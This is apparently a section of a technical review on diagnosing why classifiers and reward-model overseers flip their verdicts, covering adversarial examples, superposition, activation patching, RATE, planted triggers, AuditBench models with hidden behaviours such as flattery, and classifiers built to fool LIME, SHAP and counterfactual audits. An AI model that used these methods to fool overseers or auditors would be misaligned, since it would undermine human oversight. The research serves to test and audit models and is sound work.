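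*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) raised the most serious problem for diagnosis by showing that two changes within the same size limit can flip the same verdict even if only one of them contains anything that predicts the class. Nakkiran searched for changes that flipped one network's verdict but not those of ten others trained on the same photographs. These changes worked on the target network 98.6% of the time, compared with 99.6% for changes found by the standard search. On a freshly trained network, they produced the same wrong verdict only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard changes. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the new classifier got only 2.5% of ordinary photographs right. It had learned the visible content instead, and 75.9% of the time it gave the label that the fixed rule assigned to that content.

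Nakkiran's results for the standard search also complicate the original finding, because how strongly a network favours non-robust features seems to depend on the size and type of change. When he limited how much each pixel could change, the new classifier gave the correct label 23.7% of the time and the rule's label 40.4%, so it had learned more from the visible content than from the speckle. When he limited the overall length of the change, it gave the correct label more often than the rule's label, 33.2% to 27.3%. Engstrom and colleagues say their own networks learned more from the non-robust features.

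Such quirks can arise even when the data contains no fragile features. Nakkiran generated 10,000 images that were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple rule can separate the two classes even if every pixel changes by 0.9, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. But a network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its verdict on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The network had been robust after one pass through the data. Annotators disagree about which of two responses is better, so a reward model trained too long on their choices might develop similar quirks.

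Engstrom and colleagues accept that such flips exist and say they never meant to rule them out. They distinguish sensitivity from reliance. Any flip shows sensitivity, because a small step in some direction changed the verdict. Reliance also requires that ordinary inputs differ in that direction by enough to affect their verdicts.

Later papers disagree about how many cases fall between the two. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small, predictive parts of visible things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. The speckle would then be a trace of something people can recognize, even though they can't read the speckle itself. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) sets a harder test. It argues that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations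 from them alone, and it concludes that they fail this test. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates flips that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which it describes as blind spots of one particular set of weights.

### Two features that share a direction

Superposition offers a mechanism for flips that have little to do with ordinary verdicts. Suppose an overseer's network represents the correctness of an answer by the direction (1, 0) in its activations. It also has to represent whether the answer contains chess notation, and because it has many other features to fit in, it uses the direction (0.6, 0.8). An answer with correctness c and chess notation p then has the activation

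h = c·(1, 0) + p·(0.6, 0.8).

To judge correctness, the overseer measures how far h extends along (1, 0), which gives

c + 0.6p,

and accepts the answer if the result is above 1. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains chess notation. For the rest, p is zero and the overseer judges correctness and nothing else. Now take a poor answer with c = 0.4 and add chess notation until p = 1. The reading rises from 0.4 to 1, and the slightest further addition gets the answer accepted. The answer is no more correct than before, but the overseer has registered chess notation as correctness.

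With more features, each can contribute an amount too small to notice. Suppose 400 rare features each overlap with correctness by 0.1. Adding 0.015 of each raises the reading by 400 × 0.1 × 0.015 = 0.6, enough to bring the same poor answer to the threshold. The total length of this change is √400 × 0.015 = 0.3, while raising correctness itself would take a change of 0.6. A search for the smallest flip will therefore find a mixture of hundreds of unrelated features, which would look like noise to anyone who inspected it.

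Ordinary inputs rarely cause this problem because few of the features are active at once, and their contributions partly cancel. Many networks also subtract a small amount from each reading, which removes weak interference. But a deliberate search can make all the contributions push in the same direction.

### Evidence for interference

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer four lines of evidence for this account. The first is theoretical. Interference would explain why almost all networks have adversarial examples, why the changes look like noise, and why making a network robust involves trade-offs. They also suggest, but do not test, that the relabelling result occurs because the speckle activates interfering combinations of individually useful parts of the network.

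Gorton and Lewis's second line of evidence comes from small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then try to reconstruct them. These networks store more features when each feature is rarer in the data. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 of them at different levels of rarity. When they calculated the worst changes from the weights, a network's vulnerability had a correlation of about 0.99 with its number of features per dimension. When they found the changes by gradient, vulnerability still rose overall but dipped where the networks had arranged features in opposite pairs, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

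The third line of evidence comes from the reverse experiment, which made the small networks robust through adversarial training. This means training a network on inputs already altered by the small change that most increases its error. The networks then stored fewer features per dimension. In one comparison, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

The fourth line of evidence comes from ResNet18, a standard image classifier. Nobody can count the features in such a network directly, so Gorton and Lewis measured how well sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could reconstruct its activations. The SAEs reconstructed adversarially trained versions better, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They also found that altered photographs activated more SAE features than clean ones. In the last group of layers, the average number of active features rose from 126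 to 351 for photographs altered by a repeated gradient search, but only to 128 for those altered by a single gradient step.

This fourth result fits the other account too. If adversarial training stops a network from using predictive but fragile features, the network has fewer features to store, so its activations are easier to reconstruct with an autoencoder. The small networks are better evidence because their data contain no fragile patterns, so interference is the only likely cause.

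Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out what the best change should look like. In their artificial task, each input contains evidence for k classes and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network has to pass this evidence through m dimensions, with m smaller than k. The right answer is known after any change, so there is no doubt about whether a flip is an adversarial example. For a change of limited length, the one that most favours class b over class a satisfies

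δ ∝ Eᵀ(w_b − w_a),

where E maps the input into the narrow layer and w_a and w_b are the directions that the network uses to read out the two classes. Each piece of evidence changes according to how far its stored direction leans towards b rather than a. If the stored directions overlap, that includes evidence for classes that have nothing to do with a or b.

The changes found by gradient search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this formula, where 1 means the same direction. A close match was expected, because the network is linear and gradient search should find roughly this direction. The controls are more informative. When the layer was wide enough for every class to have its own independent direction, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that flipped the verdict also changed the right answer. When only one class had an independent direction,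 changes aimed at the other classes did not alter that class's evidence.

Stevinson and colleagues also tested whether flips found on one network worked on another trained from a different starting point. When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged their features differently, and 5% of flips transferred. When the inputs came in correlated pairs, 33% transferred. When the correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred.

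They then measured whether overlaps between classes in the final layer of vision transformers, a type of image classifier, predicted how a flip affected the classes not directly involved. For CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when they forced all ten classes through two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten dimensions. The two-dimensional classifier was also much less accurate, at 58.7% against 89.3%. Without a forced bottleneck, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79 as they strengthened weight decay, a common penalty on large weights that here also reduced the number of dimensions in effective use. Overlap in the final layer thus explains much more about flips when a network uses few dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

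Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) reach a similarly limited conclusion in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. They accept that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but consider it unresolved how common this mechanism is in deep networks. They also cite Bereska and co-authors, who estimated the number of features by a different method and found that adversarial training sometimes increased it.

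### Telling the two apart

The two worked examples suggest judging a flip by how much the features it changes affect everyday verdicts. In a linear overseer, a feature's effect is its weight multiplied by how much it varies across ordinary inputs. Measurement B has a weight of 40 and is typically 0.1 from the midpoint, so it contributes about 4 points to the score, compared with 1 for A. Chess notation has a substantial weight of 0.6 but is almost always zero, so it rarely affects the score. A search for the smallest flip takes account of a feature's weight but not its variation.

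The most direct test is therefore to remove the suspected feature from ordinary inputs. If B is set to zero everywhere, the classifier's accuracy falls from about 99% to 84%. Deleting chess notation from every answer would change at most one verdict in a thousand. The overseer does rely on chess notation in the few answers that contain it, and that may be worth fixing, but it would be wrong to report that the overseer generally judges answers this way. Likewise, an SAE feature that fires only on perturbed inputs cannot affect ordinary verdicts.

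The relabelling experiment is another test on ordinary inputs, and it does not require anyone to name the feature. If a new model trained on the flipped and relabelled examples does well on ordinary ones, the flips contain a predictive pattern that the original model responds to. The experiment does not measure how many everyday verdicts depend on that pattern.

Transfer is easier to check but harder to interpret. A flip that works on one network and fails on others trained on the same data is probably a quirk of that network, as in Nakkiran's experiment. Success on other networks is weaker evidence of a feature the model uses, because Stevinson and colleagues obtained 98% transfer from interference alone. A comparison with a much wider network trained on the same data would reveal more. The extra width should reduce interference, but the network could still learn a predictive pattern in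 the data.

Adversarial training should also affect the two kinds of flip differently. If the classifier that uses A and B were trained to withstand changes of 0.125, B would become useless to it and its accuracy on ordinary inputs would drop towards 84%. An overseer whose flips come from interference could move its stored directions apart and keep judging correctness. But if it had no room to do so, it would have to drop some features, and its accuracy might fall too. Since a drop in accuracy is compatible with both accounts, telling them apart requires checking which verdicts changed. If B was responsible, the new errors should be concentrated where A points to the wrong class.

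### Pathways that are normally dormant

Searches inside a network face a related problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied a method called activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on one input but replaces part of its activation with the value from another input. To patch along a single direction v of length 1, the researcher computes

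h_patched = h + (v·h′ − v·h) v,

where h and h′ are the activations for the two inputs. If the output changes as though a feature had changed, it is tempting to conclude that v is where the model represents that feature.

Makelov and colleagues' counterexample is a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, which gives x. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output if it varied, but it is always 0, so they call it dormant. Only the third carries the signal. Patching from x′ = 5 into x = 1 along the direction halfway between the first two units changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced the signal. The direction combines the first unit's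 variation with the second unit's effect on the output, though neither unit contributes to the output in normal operation. A search that rewards only a change in output does not rule out such directions.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. Each test sentence names two people and then repeats one of them, and the model should finish with the other name. Earlier research had traced this behaviour to attention heads, which move information between words, and found that a nearby layer, which processes each word separately, contributed very little. Yet changing that layer's activation along an optimized direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average, while replacing the whole activation strengthened it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect through the layer's output weights,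 the reduction fell to 13.5%. They also searched the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Changes along the direction they found there reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average, and by 127.5% after the same removal.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions the next layer ignores, so even a sound direction can include an ignored part and lose much of its effect when that part is removed. They calculate that even the third unit of the toy network fails the test, because the output reaches only 1.8 instead of 5. They also note that the direction in GPT-2's layer changed the model's actual answer in just 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. In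 a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues say that such a direction would probably not generalize.

The toy network can't settle the dispute. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, but the figure of 1.8 comes from leaving the remaining part of the direction at its shortened length. Rescaling it to length 1 raises the output to 5, so the third unit passes. The misleading direction also passes, because what remains of each direction is the same. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction between the toy's units artificial, since rotating the hidden layer makes the misleading direction the one that carries the signal.

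The GPT-2 results are less ambiguous, and both teams agree that the layer contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that three components with effects of this size would together change the answer, so a shift of nearly half is not negligible. An overseer's score could shift as much for the same reason. So a researcher who finds a direction that flips verdicts should also try replacing the whole activation with one from an ordinary input that gets the opposite verdict. If changing the direction shifts the score but replacing the whole activation does not, the effect probably comes from a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs.

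## How can one check that a diagnosis is correct?

A change can flip the verdict every time and still be explained wrongly, because someone has to say which feature it altered. Comparing a direction with a whole activation from an ordinary input catches one kind of mistake, where the change acts through a pathway that is normally dormant. A proposed feature should also pass five more general tests, which rule out different mistakes.

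### Five tests for a proposed feature

If an overseer rewards a feature, adding that feature to a response should raise the score, and removing it should lower the score. Testing both directions can expose a wrong diagnosis. Suppose a language model makes the edits and always tidies the text as well, and the overseer gives tidy text an extra point. Adding flattery then raises the score by a point even if the overseer ignores flattery, but so does removing it. Plausible explanations often fail this test. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o explain the preferences of three reward models, and only 35% to 38% of its explanations worked in both directions. A correct diagnosis can also fail. If an overseer accepts any response that has either of two features, removing one of them from a response that has both will change nothing.

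The effect should also appear on natural inputs that the search did not use. This rules out changes that only fit the quirks of a few examples. By removing the feature from ordinary inputs, the researcher can also catch features that hardly ever occur there, like the chess notation in the earlier example.

A real effect should still appear when a different tool makes the edits, since every tool tends to make unintended changes of its own. A language model, for example, may correct typos regardless of its instructions. Two language models probably make many of the same unintended changes, so a better second tool would be a person or a simple rule that inserts or deletes a phrase.

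The edit should change only the intended feature. This needs its own test, because repeating the edit on fresh answers may not reveal that it changed something else. In the toy overseer example, the realistic edit changed correctness along with polish. Adding both raises the score and removing both lowers it, on any number of fresh answers, although the overseer ignores correctness.

When the edit is to a model's activations, separate probes can measure what it changed. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) studied how BERT, an early language model from Google, chose verbs for sentences like "The boy with the keys locks the door", where the verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". They edited BERT's activations to switch the subject between singular and plural. Their probes then measured, on scales from 0 to 1, how completely the subject's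 grammatical number had switched and how well the other noun's had been preserved. They trained these probes on sentences in which the two nouns' grammatical numbers were unrelated, so that a probe for one noun could not rely on the other.

In the last of BERT's twelve layers, a gradient search like those used to find adversarial examples scored 0.89 for switching the subject's number but only 0.40 for leaving the other noun alone. A method that pushed activations across the boundaries of linear classifiers scored 1.00 and 0.72. Two methods that deleted the subject's number scored about 0.78 for leaving the other noun alone but only about 0.3 for the deletion itself. Canby and colleagues suspect that deletion scores badly partly because no real English sentence has a subject without a number, so the probes were not trained on anything like the result. Gradient searches did best in the first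 nine layers, so a method that works at one depth may not work at another.

Finally, the change should flip the verdict more often than an arbitrary change of the same size does. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1% of its answers. The model seems to change its answer about as often after any rewording, so the result of the gender swap is not by itself evidence of gender bias.

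Yang and colleagues then revisited an earlier study that had found models' treatment advice to be sensitive to patients' gender and to writing style. When they compared the effects of these changes with those of paraphrases that changed about as many tokens, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant difference. The same method did detect a gender bias when models inferred people's occupations from short biographies, so it isn't just too strict. They also found that comparing the model's probabilities was much more sensitive than counting flips, since a fall from 0.95 to 0.85 doesn't flip the answer.

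For activations, comparing an optimized direction with a random one of equal length is too weak a test. In d dimensions, a random direction typically moves a linear overseer's score only 1/√d as much as the best direction does, or 1/64 as much with 4,096 dimensions. An optimized direction will therefore beat random ones by a wide margin even if the search has found only interference between unrelated features.

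Random comparisons are more useful for features proposed on other grounds, such as an SAE direction with a convincing name. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built SAEs in which either the directions or the pattern of their activity was partly random. Their features scored almost as well for interpretability as fully trained ones (0.87 against 0.90), and edits with them worked just as well (0.73 against 0.72). An interpretable name and a successful edit are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found a real feature.

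For an optimized direction, a fairer comparison is to repeat the whole search on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing. The title refers to an experiment in which standard brain-scan statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

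### Why RATE rewrites twice

RATE measures how much a reward model responds to an attribute, while accounting for other changes the editing tool tends to make. Reber and colleagues have a language model rewrite each response to add or remove the attribute, then rewrite the result to reverse that change. They compare the scores of the two rewrites, rather than those of the original and the first rewrite.

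One of their examples is a film review that began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". They asked GPT-4o to make it start with a consonant and change nothing else. The rewrite began with "Great", but GPT-4o had also corrected the typos, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. A second rewrite, which began with "It" again but had no typos, also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, which is far more believable.

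To see why this works, suppose that the score is a(w) + b(e). Here w is 1 if the response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and e stands for everything else that a rewrite might change. We want to know a(1) − a(0). For a response that starts with the attribute, the three versions score

original: a(1) + b(e₀)

first rewrite: a(0) + b(e₁)

second rewrite: a(1) + b(e₂)

Subtracting the first rewrite from the original gives

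a(1) − a(0) + [b(e₀) − b(e₁)],

and the bracket contains the value of the corrected typos. Subtracting the first rewrite from the second gives

a(1) − a(0) + [b(e₂) − b(e₁)].

If both rewrites leave the text in a similar state, whichever way they change the attribute, this bracket averages zero.

For responses that start without the attribute, the subtraction is reversed, so the terms in brackets change sign. Even single rewrites therefore give the right average if responses with and without the attribute are equally common and start with equally many typos. They give the wrong average when typos and the attribute are correlated, which is when a researcher most needs to separate the two.

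The errors do not cancel if they depend on the direction of the rewrite. Suppose the rewriter adds exclamation marks when it makes a response cheerful but not when it makes one gloomy, and the reward model scores responses 0.3 points higher when they contain exclamation marks. RATE then overstates the effect of cheerfulness by 0.3 points, no matter how many responses it uses.

Rewriting errors can also fail to cancel if the attribute matters more in some texts than in others. For example, an overseer might score answers by correctness × polish. For an answer with no polish, raising correctness from 0 to 1 has no effect on the score. But if the rewriter always raises polish to 2, the two rewrites score 0 and 2, and RATE estimates an effect of 2. Both rewrites contain the same error, yet the estimate applies to polished answers, not the original. The proof by Reber and colleagues assumes that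 neither case occurs. They present its conditions as sufficient but not necessary.

One test of RATE added typos to film reviews that started with a vowel and left the others alone. The true effect of the first letter should be near zero. As the number of typos grew, the simple comparison of the two groups and the single-rewrite method showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. A second test used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model and made long reviews increasingly likely to be positive. The simple comparison attributed more and more of the score to length. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted, and RATE's estimate hardly changed.

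On several leading reward models, RATE gave much smaller estimates than the simple comparison for the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, and larger estimates for the effect of sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the apparent preference for long responses may be mainly an artifact of simple comparisons. They also examined a reward model that the company NCSOFT had designed to correct several biases of an earlier model, including its length bias. By RATE's measure, the new model reduced the length bias less than it seemed to, and it may now penalize complexity.

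Nobody knows the true effects for these models, so the results depend on the assumptions, which are doubtful for length. A rewriter that lengthens a response must add information or padding, and the reward model may respond to that rather than to the length. Some attributes also don't apply to every response. When GPT-4o was asked to make a neutral question about folding clothes positive and then negative, it produced a question about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size".

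### Planted features with known answers

A diagnostic method is easier to judge if the experimenters know what it should find. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, therefore planted 12 triggers in ResNet50, a standard image classifier. Each trigger makes the classifier give a particular wrong verdict:

- Four are patches. A smiley emoji anywhere in a picture, for example, produces the verdict "bullfrog".
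- Four are visual styles. Giving a whole picture the texture of elephant skin produces "ice cream".
- Four are ordinary objects. A fork produces "cicada".

They planted these by altering or relabelling about one training image in 3,000 for each patch or style, and one in 1,500 for each object. Afterwards the patches worked on 92% to 98% of test images, the styles on 82% to 100%, and the objects on 31% to 43%.

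They first tried 16 tools that produce heatmaps on pictures that already contained a patch. Most struggled to locate the patch better than a simple edge detector did. The main comparison used nine tools that construct revealing images without an example of the trigger. Some search for an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron, and others for a patch that flips the verdict.

Casper and colleagues showed the resulting images to 1,000 people, 100 for each tool and 100 for all nine together. Participants picked each trigger from eight options, so guessing would score 12.5%. The three best tools all searched for patches that flip the verdict, two using an image generator and one by testing natural images. People using the best tool averaged only 49%. Those who saw the output of all nine tools did slightly better, but not significantly. No tool helped people identify the style triggers.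 If people were only guessing on those, the ones using the best tool identified about two-thirds of the other triggers.

A follow-up competition invited researchers to beat 49%, and to find four more object triggers that the organisers had kept secret. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that one team set a new record by improving a generator-based tool. Five entries tried to name the secret triggers:

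| Secret trigger | Planted verdict | How often it worked | Correct entries | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 24.2% | 5 of 5 | None |
| Carrot | Drum | 32.2% | 3 of 5 | Barrel, basket |
| Chair | Coho salmon | 17.6% | 4 of 5 | White dog |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | 40.0% | 3 of 5 | Boxing gloves, Christmas tree |

Fifteen correct answers out of twenty is impressive for triggers that worked less than half the time. Some of the wrong guesses may have come from features that are legitimately related to the verdict, since a barrel looks like a drum and boxing gloves go with a punching bag. The two entries that named all four triggers both compared the altered classifier with an unaltered one, which helps to filter out such features, but someone diagnosing a real reward model has no copy of it without the shortcut. Casper and colleagues also warn that planted triggers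 tend to be unusually strong, so real faults may be harder to find.

The way experimenters plant a feature also affects how easy it is to find. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery, and had an AI agent investigate them. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts by chatting alone, and in 58% with the best additional tool, which has the model continue many varied pieces of text. With that tool, the agent succeeded up to 87% of the time on models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but the tool helped much less on models trained on examples of it. SAEs helped little with either kind of model. Success on planted features is therefore stronger evidence when the experimenters planted them in several ways.

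### Overseers built to pass the test

All of these checks become harder if the overseer's builder wants to hide something. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues demonstrated this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) with two widely used explanation tools. LIME and SHAP alter an input's features many times, record how the verdict changes, and estimate how much each feature contributed. But the altered inputs often look unlike real ones. A builder can add a detector that tells them apart and make the classifier give a biased verdict on real inputs and an unbiased one on the rest. The definition of reliance used here counts only the inputs a classifier normally receives, so this classifier relies completely on the feature behind its biased verdicts.

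They tried this on data about criminal defendants, crime in American communities, and loan applicants, with classifiers that used only race or gender. When the innocent verdicts depended on a single harmless feature, LIME ranked that feature first for every defendant and community in the test data and for 91% of the loan applicants. On real test cases, the disguised classifiers still gave the same verdicts as the biased ones. SHAP was harder to fool. It ranked something other than race or gender first in 84% to 100% of cases when there was one harmless feature, but only about 70% when there were two. The classifiers disguised against SHAP also gave the same verdicts as the biased ones in only 75% to 91% of cases.

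The disguise fails when the detector can't distinguish altered inputs from real ones, so tests that use realistic edits should be harder to fool than tests that use random ones. Classifiers disguised against LIME failed to fool SHAP, which is another reason to change tools. Looking at the verdicts on real records would also have raised suspicion at once, because every African-American defendant got one verdict and everyone else got the other.

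*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) shows a different weakness in searches for the smallest flip. Many of these searches work step by step from the original input and can get stuck before finding the smallest change. A builder can train a model so that the search finds only large changes for everyone, but finds a small one if it starts from a slightly shifted input. An auditor then finds that two groups need equally large changes to get a better verdict, while the builder can secretly apply the shift to one group and offer its members a much smaller change.

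With the method of Wachter and her co-authors, the average change that flipped the verdict on the crime data was 35.7 for mostly Black communities and 35.3 for the others. With the shift, the average for the others fell to 1.8, about a twentieth as much. That distance is measured from the original record, so a much smaller change could already have flipped the verdict, and the auditor's search had missed it. In seven other combinations of search method and dataset, the shift made the change between 1.8 and 4.5 times smaller. The manipulated models were at most about three percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones.

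Adding random noise to the search's starting point was the best defence. Even a model trained against a search with this noise could shrink the change by a factor of only 1.2, and its accuracy fell from 81% to 75%. Searching over fewer features or using a smaller model also made the manipulation less effective, though the smaller model was considerably less accurate.

The builder also has to know which search the auditor will use, and Slack and colleagues do not establish whether the manipulation would work against a different search. The auditor could keep the choice secret, but Slack and colleagues note that regulators often publish their tests. Running several searches from several starting points does not require secrecy, and it would also catch searches that get stuck by accident.

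## Have flipping directions uncovered shortcuts in image classifiers?

Searches for verdict-flipping changes have found shortcuts in several image classifiers, including at least one that nobody had reported before. It has been harder to show that these shortcuts affect many everyday verdicts. Most of the searches use an image generator, which makes changes a person can describe rather than faint speckle. But a generator can change several features together, as the realistic edit in the toy overseer example did when it raised both correctness and polish. Much of the later work tries to separate those features.

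### From a generated patch to a pasted photograph

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, looked for changes that a person could put into words and then test. They studied ResNet50, the type of classifier that later received the planted triggers. In one case, they looked for something that would make it mistake a bee for a fly:

1. An image generator draws a small square patch that covers a sixteenth of the picture.
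2. The search pastes this patch at random places in many photographs of bees, with random blurring, rotation and colour changes.
3. It adjusts numbers in a middle layer of the generator to raise the classifier's average confidence in "fly".
4. A person looks at several finished patches and names an ordinary object that they resemble.
5. The person pastes natural photographs of that object into photographs of bees and checks the verdict.

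The search in steps 2 and 3 minimizes the average of

L(f(x with patch G(δ)), "fly") + λ · roughness of G(δ).

Here δ is the change inside the generator G, and L is small when the classifier f assigns a high probability to the picture showing a fly. Averaging over photographs, positions and distortions stops the patch from depending on the quirks of one picture. The roughness penalty discourages fine-grained patterns that people cannot interpret.

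The finished patches contained coloured circles, which suggested a traffic light. Adding a traffic light to one photograph changed the classifier's answer from a bee, with 55% confidence, to a fly, with 97% confidence. The search also suggested that a blue object could change the classifier's answer from an Indian elephant to an African one, and pasting one in did this on some photographs.

The last step matters because an optimized patch can contain patterns that a person doesn't notice. In a separate test with randomly chosen target classes, Casper and colleagues pasted in small natural photographs of the target class, and the classifier's average confidence in that class was only 0.24%. Optimized patches did far better, so something in them was more effective than a real picture of the target. The classifier might have been responding to a less visible pattern instead of the coloured circles.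 A photograph of a traffic light contains no optimized pattern, so its success supports the person's explanation.

It is less clear how often the pasted objects work. For each association, Casper and colleagues show the six photographs out of 50 in which the pasted object most raised confidence in the target class. They also allowed themselves up to ten candidate objects for most associations. Suppose that pasting in any object makes the classifier label 5% of bees as flies, perhaps because it covers part of the bee. A given object then has about a 4% chance of flipping at least six of 50 photographs, and there is about a 32% chance that at least one of ten objects does so. Reporting the flip rate on all 50 photographs, next to the rate for unrelated objects of the same size, would remove this doubt.

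The association also depends on what else is in the picture. When Casper and colleagues generated images that maximized the score for "fly", they found little in them that resembled a traffic light. The images for "African elephant" also contained no more blue than those for "Indian elephant". Coloured circles seem to raise the classifier's score for "fly" mainly when something like a bee is already present. This resembles the overseer that multiplied correctness by polish, where the effect of one feature depended on the other.

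To repair the classifier, they trained it on pictures with and without the generated changes, using five pairs of similar classes such as lions and tigers. Accuracy at telling the two classes apart rose by 42 percentage points on average. This shows that the classifier can learn to resist such changes, but finding out whether it still associates blue objects with African elephants would require repeating the test with pasted photographs.

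### One direction for a whole dataset

A patch search must be repeated for every pair of classes, and a person has to interpret each result. Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, asked whether a single direction could flip a classifier's verdict on a whole dataset. They used a diffusion autoencoder, a generator that encodes an image in two parts. The first, z, is a list of typically 512 numbers that describes the main content, such as a person's expression. The second is a noise map as large as the image, which holds small details such as the arrangement of individual hairs. The generator can rebuild the image from the two parts, and changing only z produces a similar image with different content.

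The search needs just one photograph. Sobieski and Biecek make many small random changes to its z and generate the resulting images. For each image they record the classifier's score and a standard measure of how different the image looks from the original. They then train a small proxy network to predict both numbers from z. Their main direction is the proxy's gradient,

g = ∇_z [ p_f(z) + λ · p_s(z) ],

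where p_f is the predicted score and p_s the predicted visual difference. Moving against g lowers the score. For every other photograph they keep the same direction and only choose the length of the step, by trying several lengths and keeping the best compromise between a low score and a close resemblance.

On two collections of celebrity portraits, one direction flipped the verdict "young" or "old" on 96.0% of faces. One direction for smiling flipped 97.2% of faces in one collection and 97.5% in the other. They also tested a classifier of chest X-rays:

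| Verdict | X-rays flipped by one direction |
|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 91.4% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 91.1% |
| Support devices | 89.4% |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 78.3% |
| Lung lesion | 74.7% |

These rates show that the directions work on photographs that the search never used, so they are not quirks of the starting photograph. But a high flip rate says little about which feature the classifier relies on. Suppose that the score is linear in z, with f = u·z + b. A step of length t along any direction d changes the score by t(u·d), so it reaches the threshold at

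t = −f / (u·d).

Any direction not exactly perpendicular to u can flip every verdict if the steps are long enough. Only the requirement that the image still resemble the original rules out some of these directions.

Sobieski and Biecek repeated their search for a direction that flips the age classifier's verdict, starting from five different photographs. The five directions flipped 96.4% of faces on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, but they had noticeably different effects on the faces, including the eyes and chin. The flip rate therefore cannot identify the feature responsible for the flips.

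Even a single direction was hard to describe, because it changed the skin and mouth of one woman but mainly the upper lip of two men. Sobieski and Biecek suggest that the classifier may associate moustaches with age. Adding and removing moustaches on otherwise unchanged portraits would test this. The interpretation matters more for X-rays. Delzer and Bender cite a pneumonia classifier that relied on hospital-specific markers instead of the lungs. A direction that changed such a marker could have as high a flip rate as one that changed the lungs.

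For more variety, Sobieski and Biecek also compute the proxy's Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how its gradient changes nearby. They use the Hessian's eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions, and pick those along which the proxy's output curves most sharply. For smiling, the three most effective directions flipped 91.4%, 78.1% and 72.7% of faces. Choosing the best of 12 other directions for each face flipped 94.1%. These directions give a person more edits to compare, but one can rank highly just because the picture changes quickly along it, since the proxy's output includes the visual difference as well as the score.

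They also propose a heatmap to show which of the changed pixels mattered. It follows the image through a series of small steps along the direction and gives pixel i a credit of

(total change in pixel i / number of steps) × Σ (change in score at each step / change in pixel i at that step),

leaving aside the sign. In their example, the map emphasizes the teeth and the tip of the nose, and gives almost no credit to changes in a hair clip. But the change in score at each step is the same for every pixel. If a pixel changes by equal amounts, its own changes cancel out of the formula, and its credit is simply the whole change in score. In the toy case, moving from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) in equal steps would give both correctness and polish full credit for the two-point rise. The heatmap can tell pixels apart by when they change, but it has no independent measurement of what each one does to the score.

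### Separating hair colour from gender

The main objection to a single direction is that it mixes features. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a blond-hair classifier trained on data in which blond hair goes together with being female and wearing heavy make-up. A direction that crosses the decision boundary can therefore change hair colour, make-up and gender at once, and someone comparing the portraits before and after cannot tell which change was needed to flip the verdict.

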